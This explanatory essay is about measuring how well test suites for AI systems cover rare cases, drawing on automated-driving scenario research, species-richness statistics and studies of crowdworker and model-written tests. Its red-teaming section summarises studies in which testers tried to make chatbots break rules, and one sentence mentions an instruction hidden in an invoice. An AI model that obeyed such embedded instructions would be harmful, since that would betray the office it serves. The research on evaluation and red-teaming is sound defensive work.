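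The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to consider normal, critical and failure scenarios. An amendment in March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), lists tests for cars that park themselves. One test puts the smallest object the car can detect behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand further scenarios from the car's operational design domain. It could find good ones by spending time with parking attendants.

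SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed a similar power for the UN rules in April 2026. The proposal would let an authority name situations missing from a manufacturer's tests and ask for more evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026).

ISO 34505 is a standard for evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) lists it as current since June 30, 2025. The standard is voluntary for manufacturers unless a regulation or contract requires it.

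### What a ward or an office could copy

Automated driving has three advantages that nursing and clerical work lack: vehicles that record everything around them, an agreed vocabulary for describing it, and good simulators. An accounts office comes closer to having each of these than a hospital ward does.

The office doesn't record the clerk glancing at a supplier's name, but its software logs what happens to every invoice. A tester can write search rules for the log, much as Xu and colleagues did for driving. For instance, one rule could look for invoices that the software rejected as duplicates and a clerk then paid under a slightly different number. That search would find the elevator firm's invoice 0047 and probably those of other suppliers that restart their numbering. The office also knows how many invoices it handles, so it can calculate how often each kind turns up.

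The tester should then have a clerk read a few hundred of the invoices that no rule picked out, a step Waymo's researchers don't report taking. This takes a day or two and gives a rough idea of how much the rules miss. It won't reveal every hard case, since an invoice like the one with the missing first page in Suchman's office would look complete by then.

Much less of the work on a ward is recorded. The chart shows that a nurse gave a dose at 6:00 p.m., but not that the nurse first checked the wristband to make sure this was the right Mrs. Morgan. A search of the records could find the evenings when two patients shared a surname, but not the evenings when a baby "looked wrong". Researchers have to find cases like that through interviews and observation, whereas on the road they can use sensor data.

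Without an agreed vocabulary, two hospitals can't easily combine their collections. One may file the Morgan case under "patient identification" and the other under "medication". Tags would help, because a case can have both. A hospital could start with a few dozen tags for the task, the trigger and the missing information, and add more when nurses report cases that don't fit. It could also borrow TNO's maturity levels, so that a nurse's case stays on the list even if nobody has found a second example or knows how often it happens.

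Hospital cases are harder to share than driving scenarios, though, because some, like the Morgan case, depend on the names, whereas a cut-in is still useful without the license plates. Hospitals would have to exchange rewritten cases, and a credit system like Safety Pool's might give them a reason to do this.

Simulation is the one area where an office may have an advantage over a car company. A test copy of the accounting software can show an AI system exactly the kind of documents it will see at work, with no need to imitate snow or potholes. The copy doesn't include the supplier on the phone. A language model could simulate the supplier, but the tester would have to check what it says, as Gu and colleagues checked their simulated pedestrians. On the ward, a test copy of the records is enough for an assistant that only reads messages and charts. Cases that depend on a newborn's color or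 the feel of a swollen belly would be left out of the test suite, as the potholes were, because the copy can't reproduce them. The tester should keep a list of such cases and make sure that a nurse, not the assistant, remains responsible for them.

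## Measuring how much of the tail a suite covers

A manager who is about to hand the office's invoices to an AI system will want to know how much of the unusual work the test suite covers. That could mean whether the suite contains every kind of case on the office's list, how much of the unusual work that arrives belongs to kinds in the suite, or whether the list is complete.

Suppose the list has ten kinds of unusual invoice, and the accounting software counted 1,000 of these invoices last year. Invoices without a purchase order made up 600 of them. Two suites could then look like this:

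| | Kinds in the suite | Share of the list | Share of last year's unusual invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | All except the most common | 90% | 40% |
| Suite B | The three most common | 30% | 85% |

Then a clerk comes back from leave and asks about credit notes that suppliers send as ordinary invoices. The office received 250 of them last year, but they aren't on the list. Once they are added, suite A covers 82% of the kinds and 32% of the invoices, and suite B covers 27% and 68%, though neither suite has changed.

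Coverage is the share of a stated set of case types, or of their total frequency, that a suite contains. All the percentages above measure coverage, and the manager could not have learned about the credit notes from any of them, because each was calculated from a list that was assumed to be complete. A tester should report coverage both by type and by frequency. Suite B is better if every mistake does about the same harm, but suite A may be better if a mistake on one of the rare types can send a large payment to the wrong company.

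Exact frequencies are often unavailable. The car industry's ISO 26262 standard uses rough classes of exposure instead, with neighboring classes differing by about a factor of ten. A tester could similarly ask clerks whether a kind of invoice arrives about once a week, once a quarter or once every few years.

### Coverage and completeness in driving research

Driving researchers have had to separate these questions because they build very large databases and must explain their contents to regulators. *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) treats coverage as something to measure and completeness as a yes-or-no property. A list of scenario categories is complete for a particular use if it adequately captures all the relevant driving situations.

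De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) use the words differently in their review of the field, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*. They use "coverage" for breadth and "completeness" for whether each scenario has the details a tester needs, though they acknowledge that there is no commonly agreed definition. In their sense, the Morgan test would be incomplete if the tester left out the second patient's chart. A suite needs complete test cases too, but only a complete list, in Glasmacher's sense, would have included the credit notes.

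Glasmacher and colleagues argue that a list of scenarios is complete by breaking the claim into smaller ones and looking for evidence against each. They tried this on recordings of 13,499 road users at four urban intersections in Germany. Their software found 59,253 basic scenarios, such as one vehicle following another, and every second of the recordings contained at least one. The list was therefore complete for those recordings at that level of detail. Glasmacher and colleagues say that four intersections are far too few for a realistic operational design domain. They also assumed a system that responds only to how things move, so a flagger's wave didn't count as a relevant detail.

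The rule for recognizing each category should describe something definite. If a list divides road users into "vehicles" and "non-vehicles", every road user fits, so the list can't reveal a missing category. An office's list of invoice types that ends with "other" has the same problem, so the tester should count the invoices that land in "other" and read them.

Glasmacher and colleagues also find lists made by experts hard to check, because the experts rarely record their assumptions and reasoning. A tester who works from interviews can avoid some of this problem by recording which steps of the job each clerk talked about. If nobody was asked about refunds, their absence from the list means very little. Even a complete list won't stay complete, since new kinds of road user appear and suppliers change how they send bills.

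### Measuring coverage in a database

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose four measures of coverage. One of them checks a database against a list. Take a tiny database with two categories of scenario and three tags for the conditions:

| | Rain | Night | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 6 | 3 | 1 |
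| Vehicle crosses ahead | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If one example of each combination is enough, the database has five of the six, or 83%. If the tester wants two of each, it has 8 of the 12 required examples, or 67%, because the surplus in one cell can't make up for a shortage in another. In general, for a set of tags L, a set of categories C and n required examples,

tag-based coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

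where N(L, C) is the number of examples with that tag in that category, and the sum runs over every combination.

The other three measures show how much of a recording the categories account for. Suppose a bus records 60 seconds at the roadworks where a flagger is directing traffic. The software labels the first 30 seconds as following a van and another ten as a truck crossing ahead. Time-based coverage is the share of the recording that belongs to at least one scenario, which is 40 seconds out of 60, or 67%. Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users who take part in at least one scenario. If everyone who comes near the bus is relevant, that is two out of three, because the flagger isn't part of any scenario.

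Actor-over-time coverage also asks whether the scenarios include each road user for the whole time that user is near the bus:

| Road user | Time near the bus | Part of that time in a scenario | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 40 seconds | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Truck | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 50% |
| Flagger | 30 seconds | 0 seconds | 0% |

The average is 42%. Adding a category called "driving in a city" would raise time-based coverage to 100% without helping anyone test how the bus responds to the flagger. The two measures based on road users would still show the gap if the software detected the flagger.

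De Gelder and colleagues tried all four measures on drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one, and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Each of the 18 tags occurred at least ten times in every category, so tag-based coverage was 100% for n = 10. But the tags describe only the type, position, speed and maneuvers of other vehicles, so a database could score 100% without containing any rain, roadworks or police officers.

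Time-based coverage was about 75%. For the rest of the time, no other vehicle was doing anything on the list, and adding a "no leading vehicle" category would have raised coverage to 100%. The low score was useful because it led the researchers to examine the uncovered time. Actor-based coverage was well below 100% when they counted vehicles in other lanes or behind the car, because most of their categories concern the vehicle directly ahead.

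100% isn't the right target for every measure. Some combinations hardly ever occur, such as another car cutting in on a single-lane road, and it makes sense to leave them out. But a tester who is paid to reach a coverage target will be tempted to also remove rare cases that the suite needs. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding categories with few examples makes a high tag-based score harder to reach. In the tiny database, deleting the row for crossing vehicles would raise the score for n = 1 from 83% to 100%.

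### Estimating what nobody has mentioned

None of these measures can estimate how many kinds of case are missing from the list. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of sightings. Testers can use their formulas by treating each account from a clerk as a sighting.

Suppose clerks have given 300 accounts, which describe 120 types of unusual invoice:

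| Accounts of the same type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 45 | 25 | 22 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the best-known estimate of the chance that the next account describes a new type. The estimate is f1/n, where n is the number of accounts and f1 is the number of types with exactly one account. Here it is 45/300, or 15%.

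If we draw one of the 300 accounts at random, the chance that it is the only one of its type is 45/300. That account would describe something new to someone who had read only the other 299. The 301st account is in almost the same position, so it has about the same chance of describing something new. This estimate is rough. With these counts, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 9% to 21%.

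The other 85% is the estimated share of future accounts that will describe a type already on the list. The list probably contains fewer than 85% of the types, because the missing types are likely to be rarer than the listed ones.

The statistician Anne Chao found a minimum for the number of types. If S is the number of types on the list and f2 is the number with exactly two accounts, the total is at least about

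S + f1²/(2·f2) = 120 + 45²/(2 × 25) ≈ 160.

So at least about 40 types are probably missing. The formula ignores the types with many accounts. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that common species, which a sample is certain to include, carry almost no information about the undetected ones.

The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose a collection of this size would contain, on average, λ accounts of a given type, where λ differs from type to type. If the accounts arrive at random, the expected number of types with no accounts is f0 = Σ e^(−λ). The expected number with one account is f1 = Σ λe^(−λ), and with two it is f2 = ½ Σ λ²e^(−λ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums, then gives

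f1² ≤ f0 × 2f2, so f0 ≥ f1²/(2·f2).

The two sides are equal only if every type is equally likely to come up. In an office some types always come up more often than others, so the true number of missing types tends to be higher than the estimate, which is why *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species* calls the estimate a lower bound. The bound holds on average, so an unlucky sample can still give an estimate that is too high.

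A variant of the formula that corrects for bias and also works when f2 is zero gives 158. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* describes a simpler estimate, which divides the number of types on the list by the share of future accounts expected to fall within those types. That gives 120/0.85, or 141.

No formula can give a maximum for the total number of types. Suppose the office also has 500 very rare types that together make up 1% of clerks' accounts. A collection of 300 accounts would include about three of them. The counts in the table would barely change, but the true total would be 500 higher. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) discusses a related limit on the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share. Without some assumption about how common the types are, no method can guarantee an estimate that is accurate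 relative to the size of that share, however large the sample. If the estimate is 0.1% and the true share is 0.3%, the office will get three times as many cases of unseen types as it expected, even though the error is only 0.2 percentage points.

Often a tester mainly wants to know whether more interviews are worthwhile. If a further round would be t times as large as the first, a formula by Good and Toulmin predicts

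t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − t⁴·f4 + …

new types, where f3 is the number of types with three accounts, and so on. For another 100 accounts (t = 1/3), that is about 13 new types. For another 300, it is 28. Under Flanagan's rule of stopping when 100 more incidents add only two or three new behaviors, the tester should clearly keep going.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the formula performs well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that. For another 600 accounts, it predicts minus 858 new types.

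### How many practitioners to ask

If each practitioner independently reports a case with probability p, then n practitioners will report it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

This probability p is the chance that a practitioner has met the case, remembers it and decides to mention it. A single clerk has about a 12% chance of reporting the invoice to a merged firm, under the earlier assumptions about how often clerks meet and recall such invoices.

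| Chance that one practitioner reports the case | 5 practitioners | 10 practitioners | 20 practitioners | Needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 12% | 47% | 72% | 92% | 24 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 299 |

Five interviews are usually enough to find the familiar cases, but they will probably miss the rarest. Asking better questions can help as much as interviewing more people. If asking about each step of the procedure raises the chance that a clerk mentions a particular rare case from 5% to 12%, the tester needs to interview 24 clerks instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of hearing about it. That makes the target reachable in an office with only fifty clerks.

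A tester usually wants many different kinds of case, and using one average value of p for all of them overestimates how many the clerks will find. Suppose each clerk has a 55% chance of reporting each kind in one half and a 5% chance of reporting each kind in the other. The average is 30%, and the table's figure for five clerks at that value is 83% of the kinds. The clerks would actually find 98% of the easy half and 23% of the hard half, or about 60% overall.

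The value of p also depends on the person and the method. *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge*, by Chin-Jung Chao (not the statistician Chao), describes an experiment with 24 people and three kinds of task: diagnosis, debugging and interpretation. Chao and Salvendy used the same design in a 1994 paper. The experiment compared interviews with three other ways of drawing out knowledge: recording people as they thought aloud, inferring rules from examples, and the repertory grid, which asks people how items resemble and differ from one another.

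The four methods did not differ significantly in how well they captured what experts knew about diagnosis or interpretation. For debugging, interviews and rules from examples worked better than the other two. The share of knowledge that Chao obtained also depended significantly on the expert's cognitive abilities. These tasks are quite different from recalling rare invoices, so we can't use the experiment to set a value of p for the table. But the results suggest that testers shouldn't assume all clerks will be equally informative.

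The assumption of independence is probably less safe. Colleagues learn the job from each other, so they often share the same gaps in training. In a hospital, for example, half the wards might teach new nurses to watch for a particular mix-up while the other half never mention it. If each nurse on the wards that teach it reports the case with probability 60%, and nobody on the other wards reports it, the average probability across the hospital is 30%.

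Five nurses from five different wards would find the case 83% of the time. Five nurses from a single ward, chosen at random, would find it only 49% of the time, because half the time nobody on that ward knows about it. A tester who can interview five people should therefore choose them from different wards, shifts and employers. Interviewing five close coworkers is more convenient, but the fifth may have little to add.

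### What can distort the estimates

The formulas for unseen types are based only on the cases people mention, so they can overstate how much of what happens in the office the list covers. Suppose 30% of the office's unusual invoices belong to kinds that clerks handle so smoothly that nobody mentions them. As the interviews continue, the Good–Turing estimate can fall to almost zero, and the tester may conclude that the list is nearly complete even though it leaves out that 30%.

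The formulas also assume that each account is a separate random draw from the same population, as *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) states. Interview accounts aren't drawn this way. If an interviewer asks a clerk for ten different stories, the clerk will rarely tell two of the same kind, which makes types with a single account more common than they would be in a random sample. A clerk who is left to talk freely may describe the same awkward supplier four times, and the tester will count that supplier's invoices as a well-known type although only one person knows about them.

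The tester can check the estimate by counting people instead of accounts. If thirty clerks gave ten accounts each, the tester can set aside one clerk's ten and count how many describe types that none of the other 29 mentioned, then repeat this for every clerk. If the average is two in ten, about 20% of what the next clerk says will probably be new, and the estimate of 15% was too low. This check keeps talkative clerks from skewing the estimate, but all thirty may still have missed the same types.

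Like Flanagan's stopping rule, the estimates depend on how finely the tester divides the types. If the same 300 accounts fall into 20 broad categories with at least two accounts in each, f1 is zero, and so is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next account will be of a new type. If every account counts as its own type, the estimate is 100%. The 15% figure can therefore be interpreted only with the list of 120 types used to calculate it.

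Biologists face the same difficulty when they decide which immune cells belong to the same family. *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity*, which covers this problem, explains that undetected species are unlikely if every species in a sample has appeared at least twice. A tester can always meet this condition by merging categories, so the tester should decide what counts as a separate type before looking at the estimates.

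Filing an account as a new type when it belongs to an existing one can substantially inflate the estimates of what is missing. In studies of microbes, a misread piece of DNA can look like a new species that occurs only once, and *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity* proposes a way to estimate the true number of such species from the other counts. An analyst makes the same kind of error by mistaking an old type of invoice for a new one because a clerk worded the account unusually. If 15 of the 45 accounts that seem to be the only ones of their type actually belong to types that already have several accounts, the list shrinks from 120 types to 105, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 15% to 10%, and Chao's minimum falls from about 160 to 123. A second person should first reread every account that appears to be the only one of its type, which takes an afternoon for 45 accounts.

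### Comparing interviews with logs

The office's software log is a second, very different record of the same work. Ecologists use two samples to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch, mark and release some, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose the interviews produced 120 types of unusual invoice, a search of the log produced 90, and 60 types appear in both. The interviews found 60 of the log's 90 types, or two-thirds. If they found the same share of all types, their 120 is two-thirds of the total, so the total is 180. The two samples together contain 150 types, so about 30 are missing from both. In general, the estimated total is the number of types in one sample times the number in the other, divided by the number in both.

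The calculation assumes that the log is as likely to contain a type the clerks mentioned as one they didn't, which is doubtful in an office. If the software rejects an invoice, the log records an error and the clerk remembers the annoyance, so the case appears in both sources. If a clerk spots a wrong name and corrects it, the case may appear in neither. Other cases can appear in only one source, because a clerk will remember a long phone call that left no trace in the log, while the log records small corrections that the clerk soon forgot.

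Suppose the office really has 200 types, and that interviews and log each find half of them:

| How the sources overlap | In both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each finds half of the types, independently of the other | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Each finds 80% of the conspicuous half and 20% of the quiet half | 68 | 147 | 200 |
| Interviews find 80% of one half and 20% of the other, and the log does the reverse | 32 | 313 | 200 |

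When both sources are more likely to record conspicuous cases, the tester would estimate that about 15 types are missing from both, when the real number is 68. This is the most worrying error because it makes an incomplete list look nearly finished. It is probably also the most common, since a case that stops the software tends to stop the clerk too.

The tester also has to recognize when the two sources describe the same type of case. The log may contain only "duplicate number overridden" for a case the clerk described as the elevator firm that restarts its numbering every January. If the tester fails to match 15 of the 60 shared types, the estimate rises from 180 to 240.

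The types that appear in only one source are often more useful than the estimated total. If the log contains 30 types that no clerk mentioned, the tester can show the clerks an example of each and ask what they did with it. This produces test cases immediately, and the tester also learns whether the clerks forgot these invoices, thought them too ordinary to mention or never saw them. The 60 types that only clerks mentioned may suggest new rules for searching the log.

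To estimate what share of unusual invoices the suite covers, the tester needs a random sample of all invoices, because a rule-based search mostly finds the kinds its rules describe. An experienced clerk could read 2,000 randomly chosen invoices in perhaps two weeks. If 2% are unusual, that gives about 40, and the tester can check how many belong to kinds in the suite. If 30 do, the suite covers about 75% of the unusual invoices that arrive, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. That is a wide range for two weeks of a clerk's time, but the estimate is based on the invoices the office receives rather than on the clerks' stories.

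A random sample can still miss cases like the past-due invoice in Suchman's accounting office, because the completed file would have looked ordinary. The tester can miss fewer of these cases by having clerks set aside unusual invoices as they arrive on a few randomly chosen days. On a hospital ward, an observer could spend randomly chosen shifts with the nurses and record cases such as a wristband check that catches the wrong name. For the rarest cases, the tester would still have to rely on what nurses remember and choose to tell.

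## Test cases written by crowdworkers, testing specialists and models

A manager who wants a test suite for the office's invoices can get test cases from sources other than the clerks. Crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online for short paid tasks, will write them cheaply. A testing specialist doesn't process invoices for a living, but knows how AI systems fail and can write cases from experience with other systems. A language model can write thousands in an afternoon. The manager needs to know which kinds of invoice each source would leave out.

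The label "expert-written" is ambiguous, because the expert could be a testing specialist or a practitioner. Asked for difficult invoices, a specialist might write one with dates in two formats and a total that doesn't match the lines above it, because AI systems have failed on such invoices before. A clerk might think of the elevator firm that restarts its invoice numbers every January. In the best-known experiments on guiding crowdworkers, the experts were testing specialists, and no one took part as a practitioner.

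### Crowdworkers under expert guidance

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about short passages. One group only wrote questions. Another also explained what made each question hard. The other two groups went through a tutorial and three practice rounds, and the weakest writers had to leave after each round. Other crowdworkers did most of the grading for one of these two groups, and members of the research team, who study how computers understand language, graded the other.

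Each group produced about 1,500 questions. To measure difficulty, the researchers compared people's scores with those of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on questions whose answers all the checkers agreed on. They also counted questions that would fit any passage, such as "What is the main point of the passage?"

| How the crowdworkers worked | Cost per question | People's lead over the model | Questions that fit any passage |
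|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote questions only | $1.75 | 7.0 points | 3% |
| Also wrote explanations | $2.00 | 5.5 points | 10% |
| Trained, with crowdworkers grading | $5.00 | 9.7 points | 4% |
| Trained, with researchers grading | $3.76 | 13.9 points | 15% |

The writers graded by researchers produced the hardest questions, and this method cost less than grading by crowdworkers even with the researchers' time included ($4.23). But these writers also had the highest share of formulaic questions, at 15%. A formulaic question can still be hard if the wrong answers are tempting. The formulaic share is a crude measure of variety, since the other 85% could range widely, but it is a good reason not to treat difficulty as a sign of breadth.

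Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tried a different kind of guidance for crowdworkers. The workers read a short text and wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. After each of the first four weekly rounds, five linguists looked for patterns that would let a model guess the answer. They banned words that gave the answer away and offered small bonuses for challenges such as using background knowledge. One group of workers had only this guidance, a second also had a chatroom with the linguists, and a third had no linguists.

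At the end, models scored about five points lower on the examples from the guided groups. Not all of that was the linguists' doing. A standard model's accuracy was as follows:

| Group | After round 1, before any guidance | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No linguists | 84% | 87% |
| Linguists | 82% | 82% |
| Linguists and chatroom | 86% | 84% |

The first guided group's examples were already two points harder before the linguists did anything, so the gap grew by only three points. The chatroom group's examples went from two points easier to three points harder, a change of five. The linguists therefore seem to have made the data harder by three to five points. Including their time, the cost per example rose by 31%, or by 59% with the chatroom, which had no measurable benefit.

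Parrish and colleagues also trained models on each group's examples and tested them on data from other sources. The linguists' guidance did not improve results on that data, although they report higher accuracy on some tests built around known weaknesses. If the linguists had widened the range of language in general, the models would probably have done better on the other data too. This suggests that the linguists mainly closed the gaps they were looking for, but it is indirect evidence about coverage because the examples were used to train models rather than to test them.

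Earlier research reviewed in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) found that crowdworkers left to themselves tend to use a narrow range of words, sentence patterns and kinds of reasoning. To widen the range, Wallace and colleagues paid a bonus whenever a worker wrote a statement that fooled a model but not other people. They retrained the model on the new statements and repeated the process for 20 rounds, all with the same ten passages. On a test that researchers had written about those passages, models trained on the collected statements made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary crowd-written statements.

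The statements also had more varied wording. In sets of equal size, they contained 25,600 different pairs of neighboring words, compared with 23,300 in the ordinary set. But they were about 20% longer, which would produce more pairs even if the ideas were no more varied. By a separate measure, they resembled one another only slightly less than the ordinary statements did. Each statement cost about twice as much, and the models did no better on datasets with other passages.

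All three experiments used models that are now outdated, and they have another limitation that newer models wouldn't remove. Their task was reading comprehension, which every crowdworker can do, so they couldn't compare writers who knew the job with writers who didn't. They can therefore show what a testing specialist adds, but not what a clerk or a nurse would add.

### Differences between testers

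A large number of testers doesn't guarantee a wide range of tests. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to make AI assistants behave badly. About 50 of them made about 80% of the 38,961 attempts, an average of more than 600 each, while the rest averaged about 30. Some workers were much better at the task than others. Because most were paid by the batch, some saved time by reusing one template with small changes.

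Ganguli and colleagues didn't know what the workers did for a living, so they couldn't tell whether a worker had the knowledge to judge a technical answer. None of the attempts concerned computer code, although the assistants had been trained partly on code. They suggest that more domain experts might have thought to test this.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether it helps for testers to belong to the group that a test concerns. In 8,360 conversations, 225 people tried to get a chatbot to break a rule. For rules against hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions named a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group held half of these conversations and outsiders held the rest. The researchers then had both members and outsiders judge the chatbot's replies.

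Group members judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases and outsiders in 39%, according to the study's main table, though its text gives 30% for outsiders. The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to accept a reply because it had a disclaimer.

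Group members had no clear advantage in provoking failures. They got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of their conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders, a difference that could easily be chance. Firsthand experience changed how people judged a response but didn't detectably help them cause a bad one. If the same holds for jobs, a nursing test should at least have nurses mark the answers, even if someone else writes the cases. But belonging to a group isn't the same as doing a job, and the success rate doesn't show whether members thought of different kinds of failure than outsiders did.

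Weidinger and colleagues also sorted conversations from four sources into 20 topics. Three sources were tests: their own study, the one by Ganguli and colleagues, and a public contest in 2023. The fourth was ordinary users who had flagged a chatbot's behavior as undesirable. The two most common topics among the users' complaints were barely present in the tests:

| Topic | Users' complaints | Testers' conversations |
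|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.8% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | 0.1% |

The testers were looking for particular harms, and those in STAR couldn't upload files as users might, so they had little reason to raise these topics. Still, a developer who relied on these three sets of conversations would have had almost no tests for more than two-fifths of what users complained about. The contest and Ganguli's study gave testers more open instructions than STAR did, but Weidinger and colleagues found that their coverage was no broader.

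### Questions written by language models

Language models can follow instructions for writing test questions quite closely, but the questions may be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo wrote new versions of two reading tests written mostly by carefully managed crowdworkers. Sixteen language researchers compared samples of the old and new versions and often preferred the model's, apparently because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more strictly.

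AI systems generally scored higher on the model-written versions. On a test of reasoning about numbers, GPT-4o scored 62 on the human version and 85 on the model-written one. On the other test, about negation, the ranking of the systems changed too. By the strictest measure, Llama 3.3 came first of five systems on the human version and last on the model-written one. The percentages are consistent with only about 44 questions in each version, so chance could explain some of the change in ranking. But a manager choosing between two AI systems should be wary of a test that a model wrote without help. Gill and colleagues didn't compare how many kinds of question the two versions covered.

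Questions that are easy for AI systems can be hard for people. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) describes a course that randomly gave students either the instructor's exam question or one from ChatGPT that the instructor had approved. Students averaged 83% on the instructor's questions and 74% on ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's questions were also closer to the textbook, and only 24 of the instructor's 32 questions had an acceptable counterpart. An exam written only by ChatGPT might therefore have missed a quarter of what this instructor wanted to ask, though one course can't establish a general rule.

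Whether models write more varied tests also depends on how researchers measure variety. According to *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), GPT-4o mini wrote questions that varied less in wording and meaning than those in three human-made benchmarks, but drew on a wider range of knowledge. A model writing tests for the accounts office might similarly include invoices from fifty countries but give most of them the same problem.

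*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) compared models with human experts at writing software tests. When the task was to expose the fault in a particular program, the experts succeeded 93% of the time and the best model 44%. The gap was smaller when the task was to write a set of tests that would catch many different faults. Models now program far better than those did, so the sizes of both gaps are out of date.

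### Finding more failures or more kinds of failure

A model can also keep writing new tests in response to a system's mistakes. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for chatbots and for assistants that help drivers find places to go. The researchers, most of whom work at BMW, first list the features of a request, such as the type of place, the food, the minimum rating, the politeness and any misspellings. For the navigation assistants, 13 features give more than 11 million combinations, so a run of 1,000 tests can try fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

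The tool therefore searches in steps:

1. It picks combinations of features at random.
2. A language model turns each combination into a request, such as a polite one for an Italian bar with a rating of 4.
3. The assistant answers, and another model scores the answer.
4. The tool keeps the combinations that came closest to causing a failure, or caused one.
5. It swaps features between them, changes a few at random, and returns to step 2.

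This search method found up to 4.3 times as many failures as earlier methods, and 2.5 times as many on average. But a search that returns to whatever worked last time can find the same weakness repeatedly. The follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the first version revealed only a narrow set of failure types. The new version keeps an archive of failures and favors requests unlike those in it. It also regularly replaces some requests that didn't cause a failure with new ones.

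Sorokin and colleagues ran more than a million tests in three case studies on chatbot safety, car navigation and the control of vehicle functions such as lights and windows. The new version found fewer failures than a search without the archive, but more types of failure in all three. This is the most direct evidence here that finding many failures can conflict with finding many types of failure. An accounts office that paid testers for each failure could end up with 500 failures involving misspelled supplier names and none involving credit notes.

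Even the broader search depends on the researchers' list of features. A taxi driver knows that a passenger who asks for the hospital at three in the morning probably wants the emergency entrance, which may be on a different street from the main one. If the list has no feature for entrances, the tool is unlikely to try this case. The model that scores the answers might also approve directions to the main entrance, because they lead to the hospital. Researchers could learn about the missing feature from a short talk with a taxi driver and add it to the list, and the tool could then combine it with the others.

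### Do experts cover more?

People who argue that experts cover more of the rare cases usually start with how difficult the experts' cases are. They then assume that harder cases are also more varied, that a few experts together know most of the field, and that other people wouldn't think of the same cases.

There is decent evidence that testing specialists make cases harder. Nangia's graders and Parrish's linguists both made examples harder, even though crowdworkers wrote them. Neither experiment involved practitioners, who have since written some large test suites for medicine and office work.

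Difficulty is a much weaker sign of variety. A tester can make the elevator firm's invoice harder by blurring the scan, burying the date and adding a page of small print, but it will still be the same kind of case. The hardest questions in Nangia's study were the most formulaic, and Sorokin's tool found more types of failure only by finding fewer failures overall.

Testing specialists may also think alike, since they tend to read the same papers about how models fail. A fifth specialist may therefore add few test cases that the first four missed, and the same may be true of a fifth nurse from the same ward.

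Crowdworkers have the advantage of varied experience, since 300 of them will have rented apartments, disputed bills and missed buses in many different ways. They may well know more than a bus company's drivers about what passengers ask its customer chatbot. But few of them have matched an invoice with a purchase order. Suppose one adult in 200 has worked as an invoice clerk. A group of 300 crowdworkers would include one or two on average, with a 22% chance of including none. Asking 3,000 crowdworkers about their past jobs should turn up about 15 former clerks. These clerks can serve as practitioners if the tester checks that they did the work, for instance by asking how they handled an invoice with no order.

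Practitioners probably cover more of the cases that arise from their job, but mainly because they have met so many of them. They lose that advantage with cases they haven't met, such as an instruction to the AI system hidden in an invoice, which a testing specialist would think of first.

### The best use of each author

Crowdworkers are most useful for tests that depend on what the public says and does. They can supply the many ways a customer might ask for a refund. Examples in Parrish's study cost about 38 cents each. A tester should assign topics to crowdworkers, limit how many cases each person writes, and pay by the hour so that no one earns more by reusing a template.

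Testing specialists are better at making sure a test measures what it is supposed to. A specialist would notice that all the genuine duplicates in the suite are for small amounts and all the false alarms are for large ones, so a system could pass without reading the dates. Most clerks would have no reason to look for this pattern.

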